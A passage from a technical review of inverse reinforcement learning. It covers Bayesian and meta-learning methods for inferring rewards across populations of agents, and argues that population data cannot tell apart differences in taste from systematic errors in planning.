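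A continuous prior would remove exact indifference but not the disagreement. If every way of splitting one unit of reward between fruit and crisps is equally likely beforehand, the near-optimality model's probability that she prefers crisps is always at least 27%, however strict the prior on ε. If she prefers crisps by some margin, she loses that margin on the 73% of days when she picks fruit, compared with only 27% of days if she prefers fruit by the same margin. A given limit on her losses therefore allows a range of margins in favour of fruit that is at most 73/27 times as wide as the range in favour of crisps.

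More days of data wouldn't make the models agree, since the observer already knows how often the person takes fruit. The softmax form may be hard to justify, but it includes the assumption that people make mistakes less often when those mistakes lose them more reward. Without some assumption like this, taking fruit 73% of the time is only weak evidence of preferring fruit.

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf prove a bound on the computation. If the candidate rewards form a finite set with values between 0 and 1, sampling *K* policies gives an expected error in the value function of at most

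$$\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)\sqrt{K}}\Big(2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{\ln K}\Big)$$

For γ = 0.95 and 10,000 policies, this is about 0.7, on values that can reach 20. The bound covers only sampling error, not error caused by a bad prior on ε.

### What the experiments tested

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf compared the samplers on the chain task, a standard small test environment, here with five states in a row. The demonstrator was a reinforcement learner that took a random action 1% of the time. With longer demonstrations from a single task, the near-optimality model consistently beat an imitator that copies the demonstrated policy. The simple sampler for the softmax model converged slowly. It draws rewards without using the data and checks them against the data afterwards, whereas the near-optimality model samples policies that already fit the data.

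They then used the chain to test learning across agents. They spread 10 demonstrations over 1, 2, 5 or 10 tasks, drawing each task's reward from a Dirichlet prior, and compared the softmax model with the imitator. The softmax model's advantage grew with the number of tasks, but some of this growth would probably have occurred without any learning about the population. Going from 1 task to 10 cuts the demonstrations per task from 10 to 1, which hurts an imitator. A fixed prior on rewards would also have helped, but the comparison didn't include one.

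The experiment on random environments was a better test. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf drew the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution from gamma distributions, then drew each task's reward from that Dirichlet. Each task had one 50-step demonstration. One set of runs used 20 tasks and varied *c* from 2 to 8, while another fixed *c* at 8 and varied the number of tasks. They compared the results with those of the demonstrators, three earlier IRL methods, and a "flat" Bayesian model that assumes one reward behind all the demonstrations.

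The flat model found policies that earned more reward than the demonstrators did. This is possible because a demonstrator acts noisily, while an observer who has inferred the reward can plan without the noise. The softmax model with a learned population prior did clearly better than the flat model. Its lead grew with the number of tasks, while the flat model slowly got worse.

This is good evidence that the method can learn how rewards vary across a population. But the simulated demonstrators were softmax agents, so the method's assumption about the planner was exactly right, and the experiment could not show what happens when it is wrong. Outperforming a demonstrator also requires that its deviations from optimal behavior be mistakes, which the simulation guaranteed. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf preferred the near-optimality model but used the softmax model in all their tests of learning across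 agents. As listed, their many-agent algorithm for the near-optimality model draws candidate populations from the hyperprior but has no step that scores them against everyone's demonstrations.

### Later near-optimality models

The near-optimality model is hard to use when there are infinitely many possible rewards, because the observer has to consider every reward for which a policy is ε-optimal. Tossou and Dimitrakakis (2014), in *Probabilistic inverse reinforcement learning in unknown environments*, avoided this by describing the agent's policy and its value function with one shared set of parameters. They made the policy a softmax of the value function, which is the form the near-optimality model was meant to avoid. They also note that with flat priors on the reward weights and the inverse temperature, the inverse temperature is "essentially a free parameter", which the modeller can set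 to any positive number. More informative priors didn't improve the results in their preliminary experiments.

Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, returned to the idea for agents who interact and may care about each other's rewards. Their priors over rewards are fixed, so nothing is learned about the population, but they directly compare the two ways of modelling behaviour. One method assumes that the agents play a softmax equilibrium, in which everyone responds noisily to everyone else. The other infers the policies first, then makes a reward less likely the further those policies are from optimal. It does this by multiplying the reward's prior by exp(−*c*Δ), where Δ is the gap from optimal play and *c* here sets how strongly the method assumes near-optimal play.

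They tested the policy-first and softmax methods on simulated three-player games with 512 states, scaling the errors so that random guessing scores 1. When agents appeared in several different groups, the policy-first method estimated their altruism with an error of 0.024, against 0.040 for the softmax method. With the same amount of data from a single group, the policy-first method did worse, with an error of 0.352 against 0.059. How the gap was measured mattered even more. The 0.024 comes from measuring how far each policy is from a softmax response to the other players. Measuring lost value instead, which is closer to the 2011 model, gave an error of 0.392.

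The policy-first method, which Villin and Dimitrakakis present as free of a rationality assumption, infers policies without one but still measures mistakes relative to softmax play. Both of its gaps are zero when the agents play a softmax equilibrium. The simulated agents also played softmax equilibria, and Villin and Dimitrakakis say it is unclear whether the gaps capture human irrationality.

### Sorting agents into types

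A Dirichlet population lets rewards vary continuously between agents. As Ghavamzadeh and colleagues note, Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf do not try to group agents with similar rewards. The alternative is to assume that agents belong to a limited number of types, each with its own reward.

Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011), in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, fix the number of types at *K* and use expectation–maximisation (EM), a standard method for data with missing labels. Here the missing label is the type behind each trajectory. The algorithm starts with random rewards and shares for the types, then alternates two steps. The E step computes the probability *z*<sub>ij</sub> that trajectory *i* came from type *j*:

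$$z_{ij} = \frac{\rho_j \prod_{(s,a)\in i} \pi_j(a \mid s)}{\sum_{k} \rho_k \prod_{(s,a)\in i} \pi_k(a \mid s)}$$

where ρ<sub>j</sub> is the type's share of the population and π<sub>j</sub> is the softmax policy for its reward. If two types have equal shares and give a trajectory probabilities of 0.02 and 0.005, the trajectory belongs to them with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. The M step sets each share to the average of its *z* values, and refits each type's reward to all the trajectories, weighted by *z*. This is empirical Bayes with a population of *K* points, since the result is a single best-fitting set of types and shares. For a new agent, Bayes' rule gives the probability of each type, and the learner acts on the average of the types' rewards, weighted by those probabilities.

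In a small grid world, one expert avoided puddles on the way to a goal and another ignored them. From 12 unlabelled trajectories and *K* = 5, the method found two distinct policies, and the other three were copies of these. It split ambiguous trajectories between the experts. In a driving simulator, a person drove in four assigned styles. "Safe" avoided collisions and stayed on the road, "Student" avoided collisions but didn't mind leaving the road, "Demolition" hit every car but stayed on the road, and "Nasty" hit every car and didn't mind leaving the road. Given a new stretch of Student driving, the method did better than learning from that stretch alone or from all the driving pooled as if it were in one style.

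With the signs reversed, the Demolition driver strongly wants to avoid other cars but steers into them every time. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues rule out this reading in advance by fixing the inverse temperature at 0.5 for everyone, because with any positive value, a driver who reliably hits cars must want to hit them.

*Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions* (Choi and Kim, 2012) does not fix the number of types in advance. Its prior is a Dirichlet process, under which a trajectory joins an existing type with probability proportional to the number of trajectories already in it, and starts a new type with probability proportional to a constant α. If 12 trajectories form types of 6, 4 and 2, and α = 1, the thirteenth joins these types with probabilities 6/13, 4/13 and 2/13, and starts a new type with probability 1/13.

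The sampler alternates between two steps. First, it proposes a type for each trajectory by the rule just described, drawing a reward from the prior if the type is new. It accepts the proposal with probability equal to the ratio of the trajectory's likelihood under the proposed reward to its likelihood under the current one, or always if the ratio is above 1. Second, it proposes a small random change to each type's reward, biased toward higher posterior probability, and accepts or rejects that change too. For a new agent, the prior weights each existing type in proportion to the number of trajectories assigned to it and gives probability α/(α + *M*) to a reward not seen before, where *M* is the number of trajectories so far. The EM method doesn't allow for a new agent with an unseen reward.

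Choi and Kim compared the methods on simulated highway driving, with three driver types and three trajectories each. The value lost is how much worse a policy based on the inferred reward performs when scored by the driver's true reward.

| Method | Value lost, original drivers | Value lost, new driver | Types found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate Bayesian IRL for each trajectory | 0.52 | 0.41 | – |
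| EM, up to 3 types | 4.53 | 4.14 | 2.2 |
| EM, up to 6 types | 0.89 | 0.82 | 3.1 |
| Dirichlet process, normal prior | 0.36 | 0.30 | 3.1 |

EM did worst when given the correct number of types, because it often settled on a poor solution that merged drivers. Sharing information between agents can therefore be worse than not sharing it. The Dirichlet process improved on separate inference, though by much less than it improved on EM.

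Given three trajectories from each of four players of the video game *Mario Bros*, the Dirichlet process found five types. It misplaced one trajectory, grouping a coin collector's game with the expert's. The reward function it inferred for the remaining coin-collector games assigned 1.00 to coins and −0.81 to killing enemies. EM's groups did not match the players even after 100 restarts.

Choi and Kim use one softmax parameter for all agents, so differences in reliability can only appear as differences in reward. Suppose two people have the same rewards, (1, 0), but one has a *c* of 1 and the other a *c* of 3. If the model sets *c* to 1 for both, the more reliable person's inferred rewards become (3, 0), and the sampler may assign her a separate type. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf's softmax model has a separate *c*<sub>m</sub> for each agent, so it can at least represent such a difference.

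### Recent successors

Later work has mostly made the rewards or the groups more flexible. *Maximum Entropy Multi-Task Inverse RL* (2020) combines the Dirichlet process with maximum-entropy IRL, and *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses neural-network rewards without fixing the number of types in advance. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* clusters agents by their reward weights while learning constraints that they all share. The *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026) allows an agent to switch between *K* rewards in the middle of a trajectory, which Choi and Kim rule out. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) describes an earlier application that used EM to group students by their learning behaviour. It adds that most such methods handle only discrete states,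 as that one did with 17 discrete features.

Katupilla and Lakshminath (2026), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*, reimplemented Choi and Kim's approach and tested it on a 10 × 10 grid of coloured objects. With two types of simulated agent, the method sorted all 20 trajectories correctly. With three types, it scored only 0.48 to 0.58 on a scale where 0 is random sorting and 1 is perfect. The agents wanted different things, but their paths overlapped. One grid had no blue objects, so an agent that liked blue and disliked red could only show that it avoided red.

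The number of types found also depended on the settings. With two true types, 300 rounds of sampling found three types when α was between 1 and 5, and four when α was 7. The run that found two types, at α = 5, took 500 rounds.

A model can also sort agents correctly without learning what they want. In the two-type test, the average distance between the true and inferred reward weights, with each set scaled to length 1, was 1.355. Two unrelated directions are 1.41 apart. Katupilla and Lakshminath describe the weights that matter as accurately recovered, which is hard to reconcile with that distance.

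All of these methods treat differences between agents as mainly differences in reward, and leave little room for differences in planning:

| Method | Assumed planner | What can differ between agents' planners |
|---|---|---|
| Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf, softmax model | Softmax | Inverse temperature |
| Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf, near-optimality model | Any policy that loses less than ε | The kind of mistake, and its size up to ε |
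| Babeş-Vroman and colleagues | Softmax, inverse temperature 0.5 | Nothing |
| Choi and Kim | Softmax, one shared inverse temperature | Nothing |
| Katupilla and Lakshminath | Softmax, inverse temperature 5 | Nothing |
| *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* | Softmax at every step | Nothing |

Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2026), in *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, object to grouping agents by reward. They argue that if a method learns the groups and the rewards together, a failure in one spoils the other, and it is hard to tell which went wrong. Their method trains a neural network to place similar trajectories close together, groups them without a preset number of groups, and then runs ordinary IRL on each group. In tests with 3, 6 and 12 kinds of behaviour, it beat a leading method that learns groups and rewards jointly.

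This makes the grouping independent of any assumed planner, but the groups are now based on behaviour. Two people who want the same thing and pursue it differently can end up in separate groups, and the IRL step then fits a separate reward to each group. Mone and colleagues build this into their definitions by assuming that every trajectory is optimal for some reward and letting that reward represent the agent's strategy as well as its goal.

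## Meta-inverse reinforcement learning

A hierarchical model requires the modeller to choose a family of populations, such as a Dirichlet distribution or a list of types. This is manageable when a reward function is a handful of numbers, but much harder when it is a neural network that reads camera images, because nobody knows what a sensible distribution over the network's thousands of weights looks like. Meta-inverse reinforcement learning (meta-IRL) avoids specifying this distribution by training a system on many tasks that come with demonstrations, so that the system gets better at inferring the reward of a new task from one or a few demonstrations. This phase is called meta-training.

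Meta-inverse reinforcement learning has two main designs. One learns initial weights for the reward network, so that training on a few demonstrations can produce the right reward. The other learns to compress a demonstration into a short code and also learns a reward function that depends on that code.

### Learning a starting point

Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2019), in *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the first design and named it MandRIL. The reward network *r*<sub>θ</sub> has weights θ, and its loss *L* is the negative log-probability of the demonstrations under the maximum-entropy formula. The gradient of this loss compares two sets of visit counts:

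$$\nabla_\theta L(\theta) = \frac{\partial r_\theta}{\partial \theta}\,\big(\mathbb{E}[\mu] - \mu_D\big)$$

Here μ<sub>D</sub> is how often the demonstrations visit each state and action on average, and 𝔼[μ] is how often an agent with the current reward would. A step down the gradient makes the same correction as ordinary maximum-entropy IRL, with network weights in place of feature weights. Meta-training then repeats four steps:

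1. Draw a batch of tasks, and for each task *i* draw a few demonstrations.
2. Starting from the shared weights θ, take a gradient step of size α on those demonstrations, which gives the task its own weights. This is the inner update: $$\theta'_i = \theta - \alpha\,\nabla L_i^{\text{few}}(\theta)$$
3. Compute the loss of the adapted weights on other demonstrations of the same task, which the inner update did not use.
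4. Change θ to reduce the sum of these held-out losses over the batch. This is the outer update.

The outer update trains the initial weights θ to do well on the tasks after a small amount of learning, whereas ordinary pretraining would train them to do well on all the tasks without further learning. On a new task, the modeller runs only the inner update, taking gradient steps from θ on the available demonstrations, and uses the resulting reward.

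The outer update is the difficult part, because it needs the effect of θ on a loss that depends on θ′. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_\theta L_i^{\text{held}}(\theta'_i) = \big(I - \alpha\,\nabla^2 L_i^{\text{few}}(\theta)\big)\,\nabla L_i^{\text{held}}(\theta'_i)$$

where *I* is the identity matrix and ∇² stands for the matrix of second derivatives. A version with a single number shows what the bracket does. Take again the newcomer whose choices suggest that she values a health benefit at 9, with a standard error of 2, in a group that averages 5. For a candidate value *v*, the loss is (*v* − 9)²/8, which has a slope of −1 at *v* = 5. With a step size of 0.8, the inner update moves the estimate from 5 to 5.8. Had it started at 6, it would have ended at 6.6. Raising the starting point by 1 therefore raises the adapted estimate by only 0.8, and this 0.8 is the value of the bracket. In a network,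 the bracket shrinks the outer update in directions that the demonstrations correct anyway, so meta-training concentrates on what a few demonstrations leave open.

In IRL, the second derivatives must also include how predicted visits change with the rewards. Xu and colleagues derive this term in an appendix. Their formula includes only the effect of a state-action pair's reward on visits to that same pair, although a higher reward in one place also draws visits away from others. Each gradient also requires solving the planning problem for the current reward, with known dynamics, which restricts the method to environments with a modest number of states.

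### In what sense the starting point is a prior

The adapted value of 5.8 matches the value the shrinkage formula gave for this newcomer, using a normal population prior with mean 5 and standard deviation 1. When the log-likelihood is quadratic, gradient steps from θ lead exactly to the most probable value under some Gaussian prior with mean θ. Xu and colleagues take this interpretation from a 2018 result by Grant and colleagues about linear models.

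Meta-training learns the centre of this prior, but not its width, which depends on the step size, the number of steps and the curvature of the loss. In the example, five steps of the same size reach 7.7, equivalent to a standard deviation across people of 2.9, and twenty steps reach 8.95, equivalent to 18.5. Xu and colleagues tuned the step size and the number of steps, so the data can influence the width, though much more crudely than in a hierarchical model. They also found that results on a new task kept improving for up to 20 steps, even when they had meta-trained with one step. On the Gaussian reading, the prior they used on new tasks was then far weaker than the one they had trained with.

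For a deep network, the log-likelihood isn't quadratic, and Xu and colleagues call the Gaussian interpretation a coarse approximation. The method also returns a single reward function rather than a posterior, so it can't show that two rewards remain about equally probable. The helper who stocked the kitchen needed that probability to decide between the snack and the health benefit.

In the Gaussian case, if every task has a quadratic loss with the same curvature, the best starting point is the population average, which ordinary pretraining also finds. Any advantage of meta-training over pretraining must therefore come from the ways a neural network differs from this simple case.

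### Sprites and houses

Xu and colleagues first tested MandRIL in SpriteWorld, a set of navigation tasks on a grid of 400 cells, which the network receives as a small image. Each task uses three of a hundred sprites from the game *StarCraft*, which gives 161,700 possible tasks, and the training set contained 1,000 of them. One sprite is the goal and the other two are obstacles. The simulated expert's reward is −8 for an obstacle, −2 for a grass tile and −1 for a dirt tile. After adapting to the demonstrations, the network has to assign rewards on a new map with the same sprites in different places, so memorising the demonstrated path doesn't help.

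With fewer than ten demonstrations, MandRIL's rewards led to much better policies than the alternatives' rewards did, even for sprites that had never appeared in training. A network trained from scratch on the new task caught up at about 20 demonstrations, as expected if MandRIL's advantage comes from a prior. Xu and colleagues also tried two meta-learners that take the demonstrations as an extra input instead of adapting by gradient steps. Both fitted the demonstrated map well but did badly on the new one.

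The second test took place in simulated houses, where the network reads a panoramic first-person view with every object labelled. In a navigation task, the agent has to reach an object or a room. In a pick-and-place task, it also has to carry an object somewhere, such as a cup to the bedroom. There were 1,004 training tasks, and the agent got five demonstrations of each new one. The table gives the percentage of new tasks that the agent completed with the inferred reward:

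| Method | Familiar houses, pick-and-place | Familiar houses, navigation | New houses, pick-and-place | New houses, navigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the demonstrated actions | 0.4 | 8.2 | 3.7 | 12.0 |
| IRL, pretrained on the average task | 37.3 | 83.7 | 38.3 | 89.7 |
| IRL from scratch | 42.4 | 87.9 | 48.1 | 89.9 |
| MandRIL before the inner update | 6.0 | 35.3 | 4.3 | 34.6 |
| MandRIL | 52.3 | 90.7 | 56.3 | 91.0 |

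Averaged over three random seeds, MandRIL beat training from scratch in familiar houses by about 10 percentage points on pick-and-place but only 3 on navigation, where there was little left to gain. Training from scratch was a strong baseline because it could use every view in the house, more than 2,000 images on average. MandRIL's reported overall rate of 77.3% is inconsistent with the rates it should average, 52.3% on pick-and-place and 90.7% on navigation, so the separate rates are safer to use.

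Before adaptation, the starting point is a poor reward function, with a success rate of 6% on pick-and-place. It is useful because five demonstrations can improve it quickly. Xu and colleagues report that pretraining on the average task was worse than no pretraining. They don't explain why, but a likely reason is that the target object in one task is irrelevant in most others. A network fitted to the average task would then learn to largely ignore differences between objects, and would have to unlearn this on each new task.

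### Inferring a code from one demonstration

The second design resembles the sorting of agents into types, except that the types can be continuous. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables*, call their version PEMIRL. It has three networks, which they train together:

- an encoder *q*(*z* | τ), which reads a demonstration τ and returns a probability distribution over a short code *z*
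- a reward function *f*(*s*, *a*, *z*), which depends on the code
- a policy π(*a* | *s*, *z*), which tries to earn that reward.

Where MandRIL solves the planning problem exactly, PEMIRL relies on a contest between the reward function and the policy, a technique called adversarial IRL. A discriminator estimates the probability that an action came from the expert rather than from the policy:

$$D(s,a,z) = \frac{\exp f(s,a,z)}{\exp f(s,a,z) + \pi(a \mid s,z)}$$

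If exp *f* is 0.6 for some action and the policy takes that action with probability 0.2, the discriminator assigns a probability of 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2), or 75%, that the action came from the expert. Training the discriminator to distinguish the expert's actions from the policy's pushes exp *f* towards the expert's action probabilities, while the policy learns to choose actions that the discriminator attributes to the expert. This method needs only sampled behaviour, so it works in large or continuous environments with unknown dynamics.

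Left like this, *f* would end up as the logarithm of the expert's policy, which merely restates the behaviour. Yu and colleagues follow earlier work and split it into a reward that depends only on the state and a potential term:

$$f = r(s,z) + \gamma\,h(s',z) - h(s,z)$$

The last two terms have the same form as the Φ terms that leave a softmax agent's behaviour unchanged. The split lets *h* represent the value of getting closer to the goal, while *r* represents the reward for being there. Under certain conditions, *r* then matches the true reward up to a constant.

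The learned reward function may also not depend on *z*. It then becomes one average reward for all tasks, and the encoder serves no purpose. Yu and colleagues prevent this by maximising the mutual information between the code and the behaviour that the reward produces, which measures how much one reveals about the other. In practice, they add the average of log *q*(*z* | τ) over the policy's own trajectories to the objective. Suppose there are two equally common goals, left and right. If the reward doesn't depend on the code, trajectories look the same whatever the code is, so the encoder can only guess and the term is ln 0.5 = −0.69. If different codes lead to different goals, the encoder can recover the code almost every time and the term approaches 0.

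The population prior in this method is the distribution of codes, which nobody specifies. The algorithm samples from it by encoding a randomly chosen demonstration. A new agent requires no gradient steps on the reward network, since the encoder maps the agent's demonstration directly to a code.

Yu and colleagues tested PEMIRL on four simulated control tasks with one demonstration each. When the environment stayed the same, its policies did about as well as those of methods that only imitate. PEMIRL did better when the environment changed after the demonstration. In a maze, the researchers moved the barrier to the other side, so the demonstrated route no longer worked. The best imitation policy scored −28.6, while a new policy trained on PEMIRL's reward scored −9.0, close to the expert's −5.4. An ant-like robot with two disabled legs scored 153 with PEMIRL's reward and at most −28 with an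 imitation policy, compared with 331 for the expert. The ant experiment provides little evidence about new goals because it had only two tasks, walking forwards and backwards. The maze provides better evidence because it had 100 training tasks and the test goals were new.

The mutual-information term was essential. In separate runs on the altered maze, PEMIRL scored −14.1 with the term and −39.2 without it, which is worse than imitation.

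### When the reward is only a means of imitation

In *SMILe*, Ghasemipour, Gu and Zemel (2019) use a similar design for a different purpose. The discriminator has its own encoder for the demonstrations, and the policy uses the resulting code. Ghasemipour and colleagues argue that the defining feature of maximum-entropy IRL is matching how often the expert visits each state and action, and that recovering the expert's reward is secondary.

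SMILe works well for imitation. In one test, a simulated cheetah had to run at a target speed between 0.05 and 2.95. With four demonstrations per training task, SMILe missed the target by 0.18 on average, while a policy trained to copy the experts' actions missed it by 0.93. Even with 64 demonstrations, the copying policy was off by 0.47. It learns what to do only in states that experts visit, so it has no guidance once a small error takes it into other states.

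But an observer cannot use SMILe's final reward to learn what the expert wants. SMILe rewards its policy with log *D* − log(1 − *D*), where *D* is the output of a discriminator that can take any form. Once the policy matches the expert perfectly, the best discriminator outputs ½ everywhere, and the reward is zero for every action. This is the reward that Armstrong and Mindermann pair with their indifferent planner. Yu and colleagues saw a failure of this kind in one of the imitation methods they compared with PEMIRL. That method's discriminator became uninformative by the end of training and was useless as a reward in the altered maze.

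Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Generalize and Guide*, object to meta-IRL on practical grounds. It usually needs to interact with the environments of all the training tasks, whereas a robotics team may have recordings of many cleaning jobs but no access to the rooms. Their method, MPG, uses recordings of related tasks and interacts only with the new task's environment. Its reward has two parts:

$$\tilde R = d(s,a) + \lambda\,\big[p(s) - p(s')\big]$$

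The first part, *d*, is the output of a discriminator that uses a demonstration to classify whether an action belongs to expert behaviour on the same task. The second part rewards getting closer to states that the expert visits, where *p* estimates how far away those states are and λ sets the weight of this part. On nine navigation and manipulation tasks, MPG succeeded 81.2% of the time on average, 24.7 percentage points more than the best competing method for each task. PEMIRL succeeded 11.0% of the time. Liu and Zhang gave every method a fixed training budget and attribute PEMIRL's score to how much training meta-training requires, so the score reflects that requirement more than the quality of a fully trained PEMIRL reward.

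The reward *d* is sensible for a robot that has to learn a job, but it is a flawed account of what the demonstrator wants. Like *R*<sub>π</sub> in the greedy pair, it rewards the agent for doing whatever the demonstrator does, including any needless detour she always takes.

### Taxi drivers

Nearly all of these experiments use simulated experts. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2024) come closer to a real population in *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games via Probabilistic Context Variables*. A mean-field game models a very large number of agents, each responding to the distribution of the whole population rather than to every other agent individually. Earlier IRL methods for these games assumed that all agents share the same reward. Chen and colleagues add PEMIRL's code and mutual-information term, so that different codes give different games, and infer the code from trajectories.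 In three simulated games, about virus infection, malware and investment in product quality, the learned policies were close to the experts', while those from two earlier methods without a code differed greatly.

They then used a month of New York taxi records from part of Queens, divided into a 10 × 10 grid, and allowed two codes. Compared with an existing economic model of the same market, the learned policy raised drivers' calculated average profit by 2.3% to 3.4%, or 11 to 16 cents per ride, while the number of passengers served fell by less than 1%. Chen and colleagues assumed the profit function used in this calculation, which itself depends on the code, and no driver tried the policy.

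The two codes are thought to capture drivers' preferences, for example about trip length, but they could equally capture something else. A driver who avoids long trips may dislike them, or she may underestimate what they earn. If she is underestimating their pay, she would want to be corrected, and a pricing scheme built around her supposed preference would perpetuate her mistake.

### What meta-training holds fixed

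*Multi-task Hierarchical Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a successor to PEMIRL and SMILe, describes the general set-up of these methods. The tasks share their states and actions. They may differ in where the agent starts, how the environment responds and what the reward is, but not in how the agent plans.

Xu and colleagues state that every expert in their training set follows the maximum-entropy model. In SpriteWorld, the experts also share the same costs for obstacles, grass and dirt, and only the map and the target sprite change. The training experts therefore differ in their tasks, but not in their tastes or planning flaws. Yu and colleagues likewise use experts that optimise the true reward with a standard algorithm, and Chen and colleagues assume that their demonstrators are at an equilibrium in which everyone's choices are the best available apart from softmax-type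 noise.

Within these limits, meta-IRL resolves an ambiguity. A single path towards the right-hand side of a maze could come from an agent that wants to reach a particular spot or from one that just likes moving right. Amin and Singh would separate the two by watching the agent in more environments. Meta-training uses experience of other agents instead. If all the training tasks had a spot as their goal, the learned prior favours the spot, and the results in the altered maze show that the inferred reward can carry over to a changed environment. This holds only if the new task comes from the same distribution as the training tasks, a standard assumption in meta-learning that Xu and colleagues also make.

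The ambiguity between planner and reward remains, because the outer loss measures only how well the adapted reward predicts held-out behaviour. Suppose the training set consists of a thousand people like the impatient snack-taker, who values the health benefit at 10. A method that assumes patient planning learns a starting point at which the benefit is worth 2, and it predicts their held-out choices just as well as a method that models the discounting. Adding more such people would make the learned prior more precise without moving it towards 10.

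A code inferred from behaviour doesn't help either, and the mutual-information term may make the problem worse. The term rewards any code that an encoder can infer from a trajectory, whatever makes the trajectories differ. Ghasemipour and colleagues demonstrate this, though they count it as a strength. In one of their experiments, the training tasks differed in the dynamics of a walking robot's body, and the discriminator was given no information about those dynamics. SMILe inferred what it needed from one demonstration and earned a return of about 3,100, against 1,300 for the copying policy. So a code can encode facts about the body as easily as facts about the goal. If people differ in how far ahead they plan, a code can encode that too. PEMIRL uses the same planner for everyone, so the difference then enters the reward function. Reward models for language models that give each user a latent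 code have the same problem, and methods that learn the planner jointly with the reward try to avoid it.

Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025) also argue, in *Context Matters*, that existing meta-IRL methods learn a person's preferences together with how much each feature matters in a given situation, without distinguishing the two. For example, a person may want a robot to keep away from the stove only when it is hot. Her preference for safety stays the same, but distance from the stove matters more to safety when the stove is hot. To separate the two, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues add questions that show a person two states and ask in which one the robot better respects a single feature, such as distance from the stove. With simulated users, who answered according to the softmax rule that the method assumed, their method needed a tenth as many ordinary preference questions as multi-task baselines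 to reach the same accuracy. They did not compare it with meta-IRL. The separation comes from the added questions and from the modeller's decision to treat importance and preference as distinct.

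## What population data can and cannot change

Data from a thousand impatient snack-takers gave the meta-learner no information about whether they were impatient. The same limit applies to every method that learns from a population. It follows from Bayes' rule, so larger samples or better algorithms would not remove it.

### Equal likelihoods

Let *G* be the joint distribution of planners and rewards across agents. Each agent draws a planner *p* and a reward *R* from *G* and then follows the policy *p*(*R*), so *G* produces a distribution of policies, *H*. If the *M* agents are independent draws from the population, the probability of all their demonstrations *D* is

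$$P(D \mid G) = \prod_{m=1}^{M} \int P(d_m \mid \pi)\, dH(\pi)$$

The right-hand side contains *H* but not *G*. If another distribution *G*′ also produces *H*, every possible data set is equally likely under both, and Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(G \mid D)}{P(G' \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid G)}{P(D \mid G')} \cdot \frac{P(G)}{P(G')} = \frac{P(G)}{P(G')}$$

The posterior odds equal the prior odds for any *M*, and the prior odds come from the hyperprior.

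Very different populations can have the same *H*. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem that any reward fits any policy also applies to groups. Each agent can be assigned any reward and paired with an indifferent planner, which returns the agent's actual policy regardless of the reward. Every distribution of rewards is therefore compatible with every distribution of policies.

Statisticians have argued about such models for half a century. Florens and Simoni (2021), in *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis*, call two parameter values observationally equivalent if they give the data the same probability distribution. They credit Joseph Kadane with observing in 1974 that identification is a property of the likelihood, so it is the same problem for Bayesians as for everyone else. Dennis Lindley had written in 1971 that a lack of identification causes "no real difficulty" for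 Bayesians. San Martín and González (2010), in *Bayesian identifiability*, quote this as an example of the confusion. Lindley was right that Bayes' rule still gives an answer, provided the prior is proper (its probabilities add up to 1). But Poirier (1998), in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, says there is "no Bayesian free lunch", because for some quantities the posterior is identical to the prior. The odds between *G* and *G*′ are one such quantity. San Martín (2018), in *Identifiability of structural characteristics*, still calls the role of identification in Bayesian work debatable.

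### A 70/30 split

Suppose an employer offers two health plans, A and B, and each year 70% of the staff choose A and 30% choose B. The taste explanation is that everyone chooses the plan they want, so 70% want A and 30% want B. The error explanation is that everyone wants A, but 30% misread the same clause every year and choose B. An observer starts with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the taste explanation.

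She watches ten people, and seven choose A. Both explanations give this sequence of choices a probability of 0.7<sup>7</sup> × 0.3<sup>3</sup>, or about 0.0022, so the odds are still 9 to 1. After 10,000 people, of whom 7,000 choose A, both explanations give a probability of about 10<sup>−2653</sup>, and the odds are still 9 to 1.

This is easy to miss when other explanations are in the running. Let the observer also consider that everyone chooses what they want and only half want A, and give that a prior probability of 50%:

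| Explanation | Before any data | After 10 people | After 10,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taste: 70% want A, nobody errs | 45% | 62.5% | 90% |
| Error: everyone wants A, 30% err | 5% | 6.9% | 10% |
| Half want A, nobody errs | 50% | 30.5% | about 0% |
| Odds of taste to error | 9 to 1 | 9 to 1 | 9 to 1 |

The taste explanation rose from 45% to 90% only because the explanation that predicted an even split was eliminated. The error explanation doubled too, so the rise is not evidence for taste over error. San Martín and González work through the same pattern with three parameter values, two of which have equal likelihoods. They want users to be warned that a posterior for an unidentified quantity reflects learning about something else.

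Suppose a helper has to pick a plan for someone who chose B. She should leave him with B if the taste explanation is right and switch him to A if the error explanation is right. If she starts at 9 to 1 in favor of taste, and the two possible mistakes are equally harmful, she should leave him with B whether she has data on ten people or 10,000. A helper who started at 1 to 9 should switch him in both cases. Even the first helper should switch him if leaving an error in place does more than nine times as much harm as an unwanted switch.

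The helper's mistakes also don't average out across people, because a single assumption is right or wrong for the whole group. If she leaves all 3,000 B-choosers alone, the expected number of mistakes is 300, but the actual number is either 0 or 3,000. Ordinary sampling error would instead leave her wrong about a few hundred scattered individuals.

For a new employee whom nobody has observed, the ambiguity does no harm. The probability that he wants A is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.73, and A is the better guess under both explanations. Population data are also enough to predict what he will choose.

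### Watching people more closely

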